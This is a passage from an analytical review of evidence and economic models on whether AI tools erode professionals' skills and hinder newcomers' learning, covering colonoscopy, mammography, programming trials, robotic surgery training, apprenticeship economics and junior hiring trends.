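Even a firm answer about colonoscopy would not settle the question for other work, because AI tools differ in how much of a task they take over. A detection aid highlights areas on the screen, but the doctor still inspects the whole bowel and gets nearly as much practice as before. In the forgetting equation, h, the share of the work that people still do themselves, stays close to 1. An LLM that drafts a contract or writes a program does much more of the task, so h is lower.

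Few studies outside colonoscopy have tested experienced professionals after months of working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, rates the evidence on lost unassisted skill as only a "signal" that still needs proper testing. That rating is based on the Polish study alone, and the Norwegian and Japanese results would weaken the signal further.

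Studies of how professionals respond to wrong answers from an AI tool are more common. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms without AI and then again with AI six weeks later. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, appears to report on the same research. In cases where the AI missed the cancer, readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 32 per cent higher without AI than with it.

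That is a serious risk, but it differs from deskilling. The readers had caught more of these cancers six weeks earlier, so they evidently had the skill but did not apply it when the AI's output indicated that nothing was wrong. Switching the AI off might restore their performance immediately.

Recent evidence on programmers is mostly about how their work has changed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time. Most participants felt they spent less time writing code, and the researchers describe a shift from creating code to verifying it. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked programmers to rate 26 aspects of their work with and without AI. With AI, they reported less deep focus, less reading of documentation and less stepping through code to see what it does. They also reported losing track more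 often of what their code was supposed to do. But their ratings for finding and fixing bugs, and for solving hard problems independently, were almost the same with and without AI.

These answers help in deciding what to test, but they don't measure skill. If programmers now rarely step through code line by line, a researcher should check whether they can still find a fault that way.

### Surveys of opinion

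Many professionals believe that AI is eroding skills or soon will. The consultancy BCG surveyed 70 senior executives, half of whom said they already saw deskilling in their organizations. More than 60 per cent expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. But the executives were reporting impressions, and the signs of decline they described included employees accepting AI output without challenge and feeling less responsible for results. Employees could show both signs and still be able to do the work well without AI. BCG also advises companies on how to adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in problems of this kind.

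Doctors' opinions have similar limits. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries. Seventy-three per cent were concerned that routine use of AI would erode doctors' existing skills, and 83 per cent that it would stop trainees from developing those skills. Few of the specialists' workplaces had adopted much AI, so most of them were predicting these effects rather than reporting them. Marchi and Corbetta acknowledge that they did not measure anyone's performance.

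People who do use a tool every day may also misjudge its effect on their skills. The accountants and their managers noticed no problem while their software was running, so a survey in the sixth year would probably have found little concern. Professionals can also worry about a loss that has not happened, particularly after reading about one elsewhere. Marchi and Corbetta describe the Polish study as the first prospective demonstration of deskilling from AI, although it was retrospective and its authors say it cannot settle the question. Some of the concern in such surveys may come from that one study, and that concern would not be independent evidence for the study's finding.

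## Do newcomers still learn a skill when AI does the work?

More of the surveyed lung specialists worried about trainees than about practising doctors. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether trainees fail to learn the skill, because none of their doctors were beginners.

### How beginners usually learn

*Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger, is an influential account of apprenticeship. It describes a newcomer who joins a group of practitioners and starts with simple, low-risk tasks that the group needs done. Doing them teaches her the group's vocabulary and how it organises the work, and as she improves, the others let her take on more central tasks. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation, "peripheral" because she starts at the edge and "legitimate" because the others accept that she belongs there.

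One of their cases was tailors' apprentices in Liberia, who learned to make a garment in roughly the reverse order of production. They began with finishing touches such as buttons and hems, then learned to sew, and only later to cut the cloth. Their early mistakes, such as a badly sewn button, were easy to fix, unlike a wrong cut, which ruins the cloth. By the time they started cutting, they had handled enough finished garments to know what the pieces had to form.

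But newcomers can work in the same building as experts without learning their skills. Lave and Wenger also discussed apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, some of whom worked at a wrapping machine from which they could not see the skilled butchers cutting meat. The arrangement was efficient, but it taught them little about cutting. A beginner needs a useful job close to the skilled work, and new technology can eliminate that job or move it out of reach of the skilled work.

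### Robotic surgery

Surgeons have traditionally trained in much this way. An open operation usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs help from a resident, a doctor training in surgery, who learns by providing it. Residents start with easy parts, such as the last line of stitches, and eventually lead the operation while the senior surgeon watches.

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) examines what happened to this training when hospitals bought the da Vinci surgical robot. Its four arms hold instruments, which a surgeon controls from a console about 15 feet from the patient. Beane spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five American hospitals. He watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours (*Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*, 2022), then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 other leading teaching hospitals.

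*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior resident, Kristen, in an open and a robotic prostate operation. In the open operation, she leads while the senior surgeon guides her, with all four of their hands in the patient most of the time. In the robotic operation six months later, she sits at the console and watches. The surgeon knows she needs practice, but he also knows she would be slower and make more mistakes, and he can now do the whole procedure without her. She will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours. That is a sixteenth of the time, which fits Beane's estimate, quoted in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), that residents get ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery.

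Residents also got lower-quality practice. A resident who makes a mistake in open surgery usually keeps working beside the surgeon. In robotic surgery, the surgeon can take over completely by tapping a screen, and many surgeons did so often, while criticising the resident in front of everyone. One resident quoted in *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows* (Beane, 2018) said it felt "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

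Residents left these programmes legally entitled to operate with the robot, whether or not they could do it well. Beane thought at most one in five residents at top institutions were succeeding, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. The few who became competent learned in ways their profession frowned on but did not punish, which Beane calls shadow learning.

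Some residents specialised early, seeking out robotic research projects and mentors in medical school or even before it, and neglected the rest of their training. This may leave them badly prepared for an emergency. If a surgeon accidentally cuts a vein, the team may have to pull the robot away and open the patient up, and a resident who has done little but robotic surgery has had little practice at open surgery.

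Others rehearsed away from patients. Beane told Daily Nexus (2019), a student newspaper, that training programmes required about 4 hours a year on a simulator and that very successful trainees did about 300. The simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening, when the operating room was empty. One resident watched an hour-long video of a procedure perhaps 200 times. But surgeons tend to publish videos of operations that went well, and some senior surgeons complained that the simulators included too few of the ways one problem leads to another. Residents could therefore learn the movements without learning how to recover from a mistake.

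A third group of residents found operations with little supervision. Some worked under star surgeons who ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part. Others moved temporarily to hospitals with less experience with the robot, where a resident from a famous programme looked like an expert. Residents in this third group were often tense, and they worked at the limit of their ability while learning on patients, sometimes against hospital policy.

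Shadow learning also widened the gap between residents. A resident who had practised on the simulator impressed the surgeon and got more time at the console, which left less for the other residents.

Beane's evidence is strong on how residents lost chances to practise, because he could compare open and robotic surgery in the same hospitals. It is weaker on how many failed to learn, because his estimate of one in five is a judgement and he did not test residents' skill or follow their later patients. The successful residents may also have already been more talented or ambitious, in which case the same methods might help other residents less.

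### What the team loses when the surgeon leaves the table

The robot also affected people who were not training to be surgeons. *Losing Touch* (Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman, 2020) reports a 25-month field study of teams that used the da Vinci. Surgeons gained some abilities at the console, such as finer control of the instruments, but lost others because they no longer touched the patient or stood among their colleagues.

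Much of the coordination in an operating room relies on the senses. A nurse sees the surgeon's hand move and has the next instrument ready. In Fadden's *What Robotic Surgery Reveals About Organizational Change*, an article about the study, Faraj calls this kind of anticipation "a collective magic". A surgeon looking into a console cannot take part in the same way. Beane notes that if one of the robot's arms hits the patient's head, the surgeon won't know unless somebody mentions it. The team has to describe what the surgeon would once have seen or felt.

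In *Sensing (Co)operations*, Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019) studied two teaching hospitals and also found teams adjusting to the loss of shared sight and touch. Teams can still coordinate after the change, but they depend on people at the bedside who know what is worth mentioning.

As residents moved to the console to watch the surgeon, nurses increasingly took their place beside the patient and took on surgical tasks that required new skills. Some became specialised robotic surgical nurses. On Lave and Wenger's account, we would expect this, because the nurses now had a useful job next to the patient. Beane also saw some residents take technical questions to experienced scrub technicians instead of the surgeon. These technicians prepare patients and pass instruments, and they had watched thousands of operations from start to finish.

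### From robots to AI

The da Vinci surgical robot kept residents from learning because it made their help optional, even though it does not interpret anything and a surgeon controls its every movement. An AI model can also keep a junior employee from learning by making their help optional, without replacing any senior employee.

Beane describes a study by Callen Anthony of an investment bank where software helped value companies for mergers. Junior analysts pulled raw reports from the systems and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them. This saved the partners' time and kept beginners' mistakes away from clients, but the juniors no longer saw how anyone reached a valuation.

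In one group, juniors and partners ignored this division of labour and did the analysis together. The work was slower, and the juniors introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But they learned the entire valuation process and discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The bank might never have found this out if the juniors had only collected the reports.

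AI may also reduce the everyday contact through which programmers learn from one another. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* said that with AI they discussed problems with peers less, reviewed less of other people's code and received less feedback on their own code. These are impressions from programmers in general, so they do not show that beginners learn less. To find out whether beginners do, researchers have to decide who gets the AI and then test everyone without it.

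### A trial with programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a trial at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints a line every second while other parts of the program keep running. All of them could read instructions and search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

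In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

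The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and had to resolve them on their own. Many of these errors came from misusing the features of Trio that the quiz covered. The explanation is plausible and fits Dewey's view that inquiry starts with a felt difficulty, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors independently of AI use.

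Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants who had AI into six patterns of use.

| What participants did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
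| Asked only conceptual questions and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups in the first and fourth rows both let the AI write the code, but the first group then asked questions about it. This fits Varone and colleagues' claim that people learn from AI output when they question it. However, the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost.

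People who used the AI's code scored about the same whether they pasted it or typed it out themselves. Making trainees copy AI code by hand to help them learn would probably be a waste of time.

None of the 52 programmers had a skill in Trio to lose, though news coverage has presented the trial as evidence of skill loss. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), for example, reports it alongside the Polish colonoscopy study. In the same article, Crowston describes the problem better, as people "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own.

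### Extending one's own program

Programmers increasingly use agents that edit code directly, which leaves them less to do than a chat assistant does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent with 54 computer science students who had to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half, chosen at random, used the agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

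The students with the agent produced more accurate pages in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Even those who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average. Students with weak web skills submitted agent-written code as accurate as the stronger students' but understood it less. A manager who looked only at finished work therefore couldn't tell which of them needed help.

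The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. This tests know-how more directly than a quiz does, because they had to make something work. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because it started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first page, the agent group did worse. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent affected that accuracy. Giving everyone an unfamiliar program to extend would have removed the head start, but would not have tested whether students could work with their own code.

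### Practice scores and exam scores

The largest of these experiments took place in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 students either ordinary practice or practice with one of two tools built on the LLM GPT-4. One tool worked like standard ChatGPT. The other was a tutor, instructed to make students work on the problem instead of giving them the answer.

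During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When they all then took an exam without AI, the students who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without it. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the chatbot as a crutch.

The tutor largely avoided this harm, but students who used it did not score significantly better on the exam than students without AI, even though their practice scores had more than doubled (Tsipursky, 2026, *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*). Practice scores therefore did not show how much students had learned with either tool.

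Some evidence suggests that using AI does not always harm learning. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted development, notes an earlier study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not damage learning. The customer-support agents who kept some of their speed during outages may also have learned from AI. Tsipursky suggests that results differ because people use the advice differently. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can adjust next time, while a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Neither study was designed to test this hypothesis, and the evidence from the outages is only suggestive.

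### How much of this is tacit skill?

A quiz mostly tests know-that. Ryle's weak chess player would do well in a quiz on the maxims of chess. The questions about finding errors come closer to testing skill, but the programmer answering them already knows that something is wrong. At work, much of the skill is in suspecting a fault in a program that seems to run well. A mathematics exam tests whether students can do something, but usually with problems that resemble those they practised.

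The trials could therefore understate the harm to tacit skill. People who struggled with Trio's errors may have gained a feel for how it goes wrong that the quiz didn't measure. But the trials could also exaggerate the harm, because the programmers were working quickly for a flat fee and had no job that required Trio. If they had used it every day, the AI group might have caught up within weeks. Shen and Tamkin accept that skills form over months or years, and leave open whether a quiz taken minutes after the task predicts what people can do later.

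Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing measurements cannot show whether AI erodes skill formation across society. Records of AI use show which tasks people do with AI, but not what they could do without it. Experiments do test people without AI, but only in narrow settings. Fan proposes linking the two kinds of data, with users' consent, and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt.

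A workplace trial could follow that plan with new employees. For six months, one randomly chosen group would use an AI model that gives complete answers, and another would use one that comments on their attempts. Everyone would then work on unfamiliar cases without AI, and some cases would contain a problem that nobody had mentioned. For example, programmers might have to add a feature to a program with a hidden fault, while surgical residents might face unexpected bleeding in a simulated operation. Experts who did not know which group each participant was in would judge what the participant noticed, what they did next and whether it worked. Repeating the test at six, twelve and twenty-four months would show whether the weaker group was only slower to learn.

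Such a trial would have to be much larger than Shen and Tamkin's. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Shen and Tamkin found a d of 0.74, which calls for about 29 people per group, slightly more than they had. If the lasting difference were 0.3, the trial would need about 178 per group, and few employers take on 356 comparable beginners at once.

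Keeping a comparison group away from AI for months would be harder still. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35 and 25 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite a stricter warning in the second. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly for this reason. A long trial would probably have to do something similar, so it could show which kind of AI is better for beginners but not whether they would have learned more without any.

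## Will firms and markets preserve tacit knowledge unaided?

Employers have usually placed beginners near experts because the beginners did useful work. If AI does that work instead, employers may stop offering these positions, even where the skill beginners would learn is worth far more over a career than it costs to teach.

### How novices pay for training

The economist Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to pay to teach general skills, which an employee could also use elsewhere. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which has little reason to spend millions training analysts if JPMorgan can then hire them.

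The trainee benefits most from learning a general skill, so it would make sense for her to pay for the training. But few beginners have the money, and lenders are unlikely to advance it because they cannot repossess a feel for which deals will fall through the way they can a house. A contract to teach tacit knowledge would also be hard to enforce, because a court could not easily check whether the expert had passed it on.

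Novices therefore exchange their labour for training. In Garicano's example, a law firm bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year associate. She earns less than she brings in, and the difference pays for her training. Once software can review the contracts, she has much less to offer in return for training, as did the surgical residents once the robot made their help unnecessary.

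Such bargains can also fail without AI. Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* suggests that they had already failed in British skilled trades, because workers who could easily move took their skills with them. Fetzer gives no figures, so this is a conjecture.

Firms have a better reason to preserve knowledge that is useful only to them, such as how one particular ward handles emergencies at night, because no rival will hire away a nurse for it. Even then, they can act to preserve it only if managers know that it exists and is at risk, and the managers at the accounting firm did not know this.

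### Who trains with whom

In the main model of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide 2026, first released in 2025), people acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert. They live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert combines her own skill with a fixed set of routine tasks, some of which machines can do. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.

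An expert with skill q produces

q × m^I × h^(N−I)

where N is the number of routine tasks, I is the number that machines can do, and m and h are the productivity of machines and novices. Machines are better than novices at the tasks they can do, so experts automate all of them. Each remaining task takes one novice, so an expert trains N − I novices. Ide assumes that this number is greater than one.

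Novices compete for places with the best experts by accepting lower pay, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, so their wage cannot fall below zero. In practice, a wage of zero might mean an unpaid placement or very long hours for modest pay.

The least skilled experts cannot hire anyone at a profit, so they produce nothing. More skilled experts hire novices, and can pay them less the more they have to teach. The most skilled experts have more novices willing to work for nothing than they have places. Ide thinks this may help explain why McKinsey accepts only 0.6 per cent of applicants, but acknowledges that firms also reject applicants to select for talent.

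The economy grows because the best experts each pass their skill to several novices while the worst pass theirs to nobody. In the long run, output is multiplied in every generation by

(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptional skill is less rare. If θ is 0.5 and each expert trains four novices, output doubles every generation. If each trains only two, it grows by 41 per cent.

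To illustrate the effect of automation, suppose there are eight novices and four experts with skills of 10, 6, 3 and 2, and each active expert's output equals their skill. If each expert needs four novices, the two best experts take all eight. Output is 16, and the average skill of the next generation is 8.

After automation, each expert needs only two novices, so all four experts can work and output rises to 21. But four of the eight novices now learn from the experts with skills of 3 and 2, and the next generation's average skill falls to 5.25. Employment figures would not show this decline, because all eight novices still have jobs.

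It is worth following the example further. Each time, the eight novices become the next experts and eight new novices arrive.

| Generation | Output, four novices per expert | Average skill passed on | Output, two novices per expert | Average skill passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 21 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

In this small economy, automation delays the spread of the best expert's skill by one generation, but output is higher throughout. The delay does no lasting harm because nobody's skill can exceed 10.

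Ide's model has no such ceiling. There are always better methods that have not yet spread, so slower spreading reduces output by more with each generation. In the case Ide plots, automation raises output by about 68 per cent at first. Three generations later, output is slightly below what it would have been without automation, and the gap keeps growing. Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast.

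Ide defends the lack of a ceiling as shorthand for a world in which people of limited ability can draw on an endless supply of better ideas. That seems more reasonable for surgery, where techniques keep improving, than for fixed-asset accounting, where someone who has mastered the rules has little left to discover.

The market does not correct the loss because wages cannot fall below zero. Suppose a top expert is about to replace a novice with a machine. The novice would pay to keep her place, since it would raise her income for life and later let her attract low-paid novices of her own. But she already works for nothing, so she cannot offer to take a lower wage. The expert therefore compares the machine only with the novice's current work. If future income is discounted lightly enough, the total discounted income of all generations can fall even though every expert chooses sensibly.

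### When automation helps novices

Automation may also give experts time to take on more work. Suppose the experts with skills of 10 and 6 can now each run two projects, with two novices on each. They again take all eight novices, so the average skill of the next generation is 8, as it was before automation, while output doubles to 32.

Ide calls this the scale effect. An expert who runs μ projects trains μ × (N − I) novices, so the number trained rises only if μ rises by a larger proportion than N − I falls. Ide expects μ to rise too little if machines are only slightly better than novices, because they then save little time. However good the machines are, μ may also rise too little if the expert spends most of their time supervising the remaining novices.

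Technology can also create work for novices. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic that clerks used to do, but junior analysts then had to prepare data and check complicated formulas. Ide also finds that automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does not harm the spread of skill. This would apply to the meat-wrapping that kept apprentice butchers away from the cutting, provided the apprentices then moved closer to the butchers instead of losing their jobs.

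The assumption that a novice inherits her mentor's exact skill is extreme, but two studies, neither about automation, offer some evidence that it matters whom people work with. In one, cited by Ide, younger engineers at a Fortune 500 firm received more feedback and later wrote better code when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. The other found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

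People also learn from the work itself. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an economy where workers gain skill through the tasks they perform and some later become managers. A worker there could lose practice to a machine even if she kept the same mentor. Ide's main result does not depend on that loss, which makes it more striking, but it also means that Ide's model leaves out what happened to the programmers who let AI write their code.

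### When an apprenticeship pays

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask whether experts still benefit from training novices. A trainee can leave at any time and sell what she has learned, so the expert has to hold back enough knowledge to give her a reason to stay. This is one reason apprenticeships can last longer than the subject seems to require.

AI changes this bargain because trainees must know more than the AI before they have anything useful to sell. It may also increase how much they can produce once fully trained. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Martinez, 2026) describes how this could work in a law firm. Junior associates start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they finish their training sooner, so the partners profit from them for less time.

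Garicano and Rayo summarise the balance with the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

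A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Let X be the yearly output of a fully trained person, and let r be the rate at which both sides discount future income. The novice works unpaid for T years and then keeps everything she produces. With s years to go, she will stay only if she could not earn more elsewhere than

X × e^(−rs)

because waiting s years for X is worth the same to her as having that smaller amount now. The expert lets her knowledge grow along this path and keeps what she produces in the meantime. At the start of the training, the expert's total gain is worth

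T × X × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. The expert therefore does best to give the novice enough knowledge on the first day to produce X/e, about 37 per cent of full output, and release the rest over 1/r years. If AI alone produces less than X/e, the expert can keep to this plan, since the novice is ahead of the AI from the first day. If AI produces more, the novice has to start at a higher level, and the expert has less knowledge left to sell.

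Suppose r is 20 per cent a year, so that training took five years before AI. If a graduate produces twice as much as AI, training shrinks to about three and a half years, but the expert's gain falls by only 6 per cent. If she produces 1.2 times as much, training lasts less than a year and the gain falls by 59 per cent.

In this version, a ratio slightly below e is therefore not disastrous. The danger comes when the gain no longer covers the fixed costs of taking someone on, such as recruitment. Garicano (2025) likewise warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that high onboarding costs make collapse more likely. The calculation also holds X constant. If AI doubled what a graduate could produce, the expert could earn more than before at a ratio well below e.

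Shorter training is also better for the trainee, as long as somebody still offers it, because she reaches full skill sooner and spends less time working for someone else's benefit. Where AI leaves an apprenticeship untouched, the expert may still be able to teach slowly.

A firm would find the ratio hard to measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo defined it as the value of a graduate who uses AI divided by what AI produces alone. An experienced person's judgement may make a difference only in a few unusual cases a year, so a firm that measured output over a month without such cases could conclude that its experts add little to what AI does, and stop training new ones.

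### General knowledge and accurate advice

A trainee's knowledge can also benefit people she never meets. If a programmer works out why a rare error occurs and posts the answer online, thousands of others can use it. She gains almost nothing when they do, so she has little reason to consider their benefit when deciding how hard to study the problem. Economists call such a benefit to others an externality.

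Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this externality in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as the condition of one patient. People learn because they want context-specific knowledge for their own decisions, and as a by-product their learning adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares.

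Good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. Suppose a doctor is right about the disease 90 per cent of the time and about the patient's circumstances 80 per cent of the time. If she must be right about both and the two are independent, she succeeds in 72 per cent of cases. An AI system that raises her accuracy about the patient's circumstances to 95 per cent lifts her success rate to about 86 per cent. But if doctors then study less and her accuracy about the disease falls to 70 per cent, she succeeds in only about 67 per cent of cases, fewer than before she had AI.

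General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear for example. In the model, the stock of it changes according to

1/G(t+1) = 1/(G(t) + c(t)) + d

where G is the stock, c is what people's learning adds, and d measures how quickly the world changes. The addition c is larger when people put in more effort and when more of them pool what they learn. With d at 0.1 and c at 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5. If AI permanently halves c, the stock falls to about 3.9 and settles there.

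This erosion becomes collapse only if the smaller stock of general knowledge also makes context-specific knowledge less useful. People then have less reason to learn, so they add less to the stock and it shrinks further. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this feedback can reduce the stock to zero if a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4 per cent.

When effort is that elastic and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a community keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough and eventually loses all of it otherwise. Above that threshold, every community eventually loses all of it, and the AI's advice becomes worthless because nobody has the general knowledge to use it. When effort is less elastic, communities keep some general knowledge, but more accurate AI still leaves them with less.

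The figure of 4 comes from the model's equations, not from data. In one of the paper's extensions, it changes with how closely contributions to general knowledge depend on effort. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), notes that people are less likely to cut back on learning in professions with compulsory training.

#### Policy results

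Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that more accurate AI benefits society only up to a point. A regulator could therefore add random errors to its recommendations so that people still have a reason to learn. If general knowledge is already too low, the best policy in the model is to suppress the recommendations until it recovers. The regulator would then permit them with a permanent limit on accuracy, adding errors only if the AI would otherwise exceed it.

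The ban would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice than is available. The model understates this harm because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so any harm during the ban carries no weight, however many people it affects. A regulator would also have to know how elastic effort is, which nobody has measured.

Pooling what people learn is a much easier policy to defend because, in the model, better public forums or professional networks increase general knowledge and always improve welfare. They also raise the accuracy that AI can reach before collapse becomes inevitable. But this threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share what they know, so each further increase requires a much larger community.

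#### Why this is not a model of tacit loss

The possible "knowledge collapse" in the paper's model is a loss of shared general knowledge, rather than of tacit knowledge in particular. The paper's examples include basic anatomy, standard treatments and written answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, much of which is codified. In the model, AI supplies context-specific knowledge, which is closer to the tacit knowledge a nurse uses when she judges that a particular patient looks worse today.

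The model also leaves out deskilling. Each person lives for one period and learns about a new situation from scratch, so nobody builds a skill through practice or loses one through disuse. An organization could lose all its experienced nurses' judgement while general medical knowledge kept growing, or the reverse. The externality may still apply to tacit knowledge, since an expert who trains a novice also benefits that novice's future trainees, but that is Ide's argument, in which the effect comes from who trains with whom.

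#### Criticism of the assumptions

The most important question about the model is probably whether AI can add to general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicted the structures of many proteins, and comparable systems in mathematics and weather prediction. AI might also help a doctor write up a difficult case for publication, so that less effort produces more shared knowledge.

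In one extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds a fixed amount of new general knowledge each period. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But this result assumes that the AI's rate of discovery stays constant while its advice improves. If both improve together, as they well might, the stock could grow.

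Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model fixes the categories of knowledge in advance, so it cannot count new skills that people develop by working with AI. They think the proposed limit on accuracy is politically unrealistic, because no developer wants to make its product worse and countries would struggle to enforce a common rule. They note that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memories, but this argument is weaker, and they accept that AI may be different because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results.

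Robbins, another critic, argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out older people whose main contribution is to maintain and pass on what others need to know. They would do this whether or not they needed advice about their own problems, so AI would not discourage them. Adding even a few of them to the model would stop general knowledge from falling to zero. This is a good objection to the prediction of complete collapse, but such people were once novices. If AI leaves fewer places for novices, there may eventually be fewer experts to maintain and pass on knowledge.

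The main evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow. A study cited by Kallel and El Louadi found that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. People may be learning less, or they may be working through the same problems in private conversations. In that case there would still be less for others to read, but the programmers themselves would not necessarily know less.

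### Junior hiring

If AI is breaking the bargain between novices and experts, we would expect employers to be hiring fewer juniors for work that AI can do. Ide reports two American studies from 2025 that found this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no corresponding decline among senior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 per cent relative to firms that did not adopt it, while senior employment was unaffected.

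These figures are comparisons, so they do not mean that 16 per cent of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Garicano (2025) writes in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that the firms in the Hosseini and Lichtinger study cut junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly, and promoted more of the juniors they already had. Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent* adds that the job losses in the Brynjolfsson study were concentrated where AI does the work rather than helping a person do it. That pattern fits the idea that juniors suffer when they have less labour to offer.

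Newer research partly supports these findings. Ide cites a 2026 study by Atkinson and Yamco, which found that young workers' share of employment fell in sectors exposed to AI, and a British study with results similar to the American ones. But Johnston and Makridis found that younger workers gained jobs and pay after AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think the data were too coarse to detect the losses. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young people in administrative jobs but helped those in production. In Denmark, a 2026 study by Humlum and Vestergaard found that many workers used chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little effect on earnings.

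Employers may also have cut junior hiring for other reasons. The Silicon Continent essay mentions the economic cycle and a correction after firms overhired in 2021. It cites a 25 per cent fall in new-graduate hiring, but Garicano calls such trends the weakest kind of evidence about AI. The Brynjolfsson and Hosseini studies are stronger evidence because, as Ide notes, their estimates hold up after allowing for several economy-wide and industry trends. Still, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and adopters may already have planned to employ fewer juniors.

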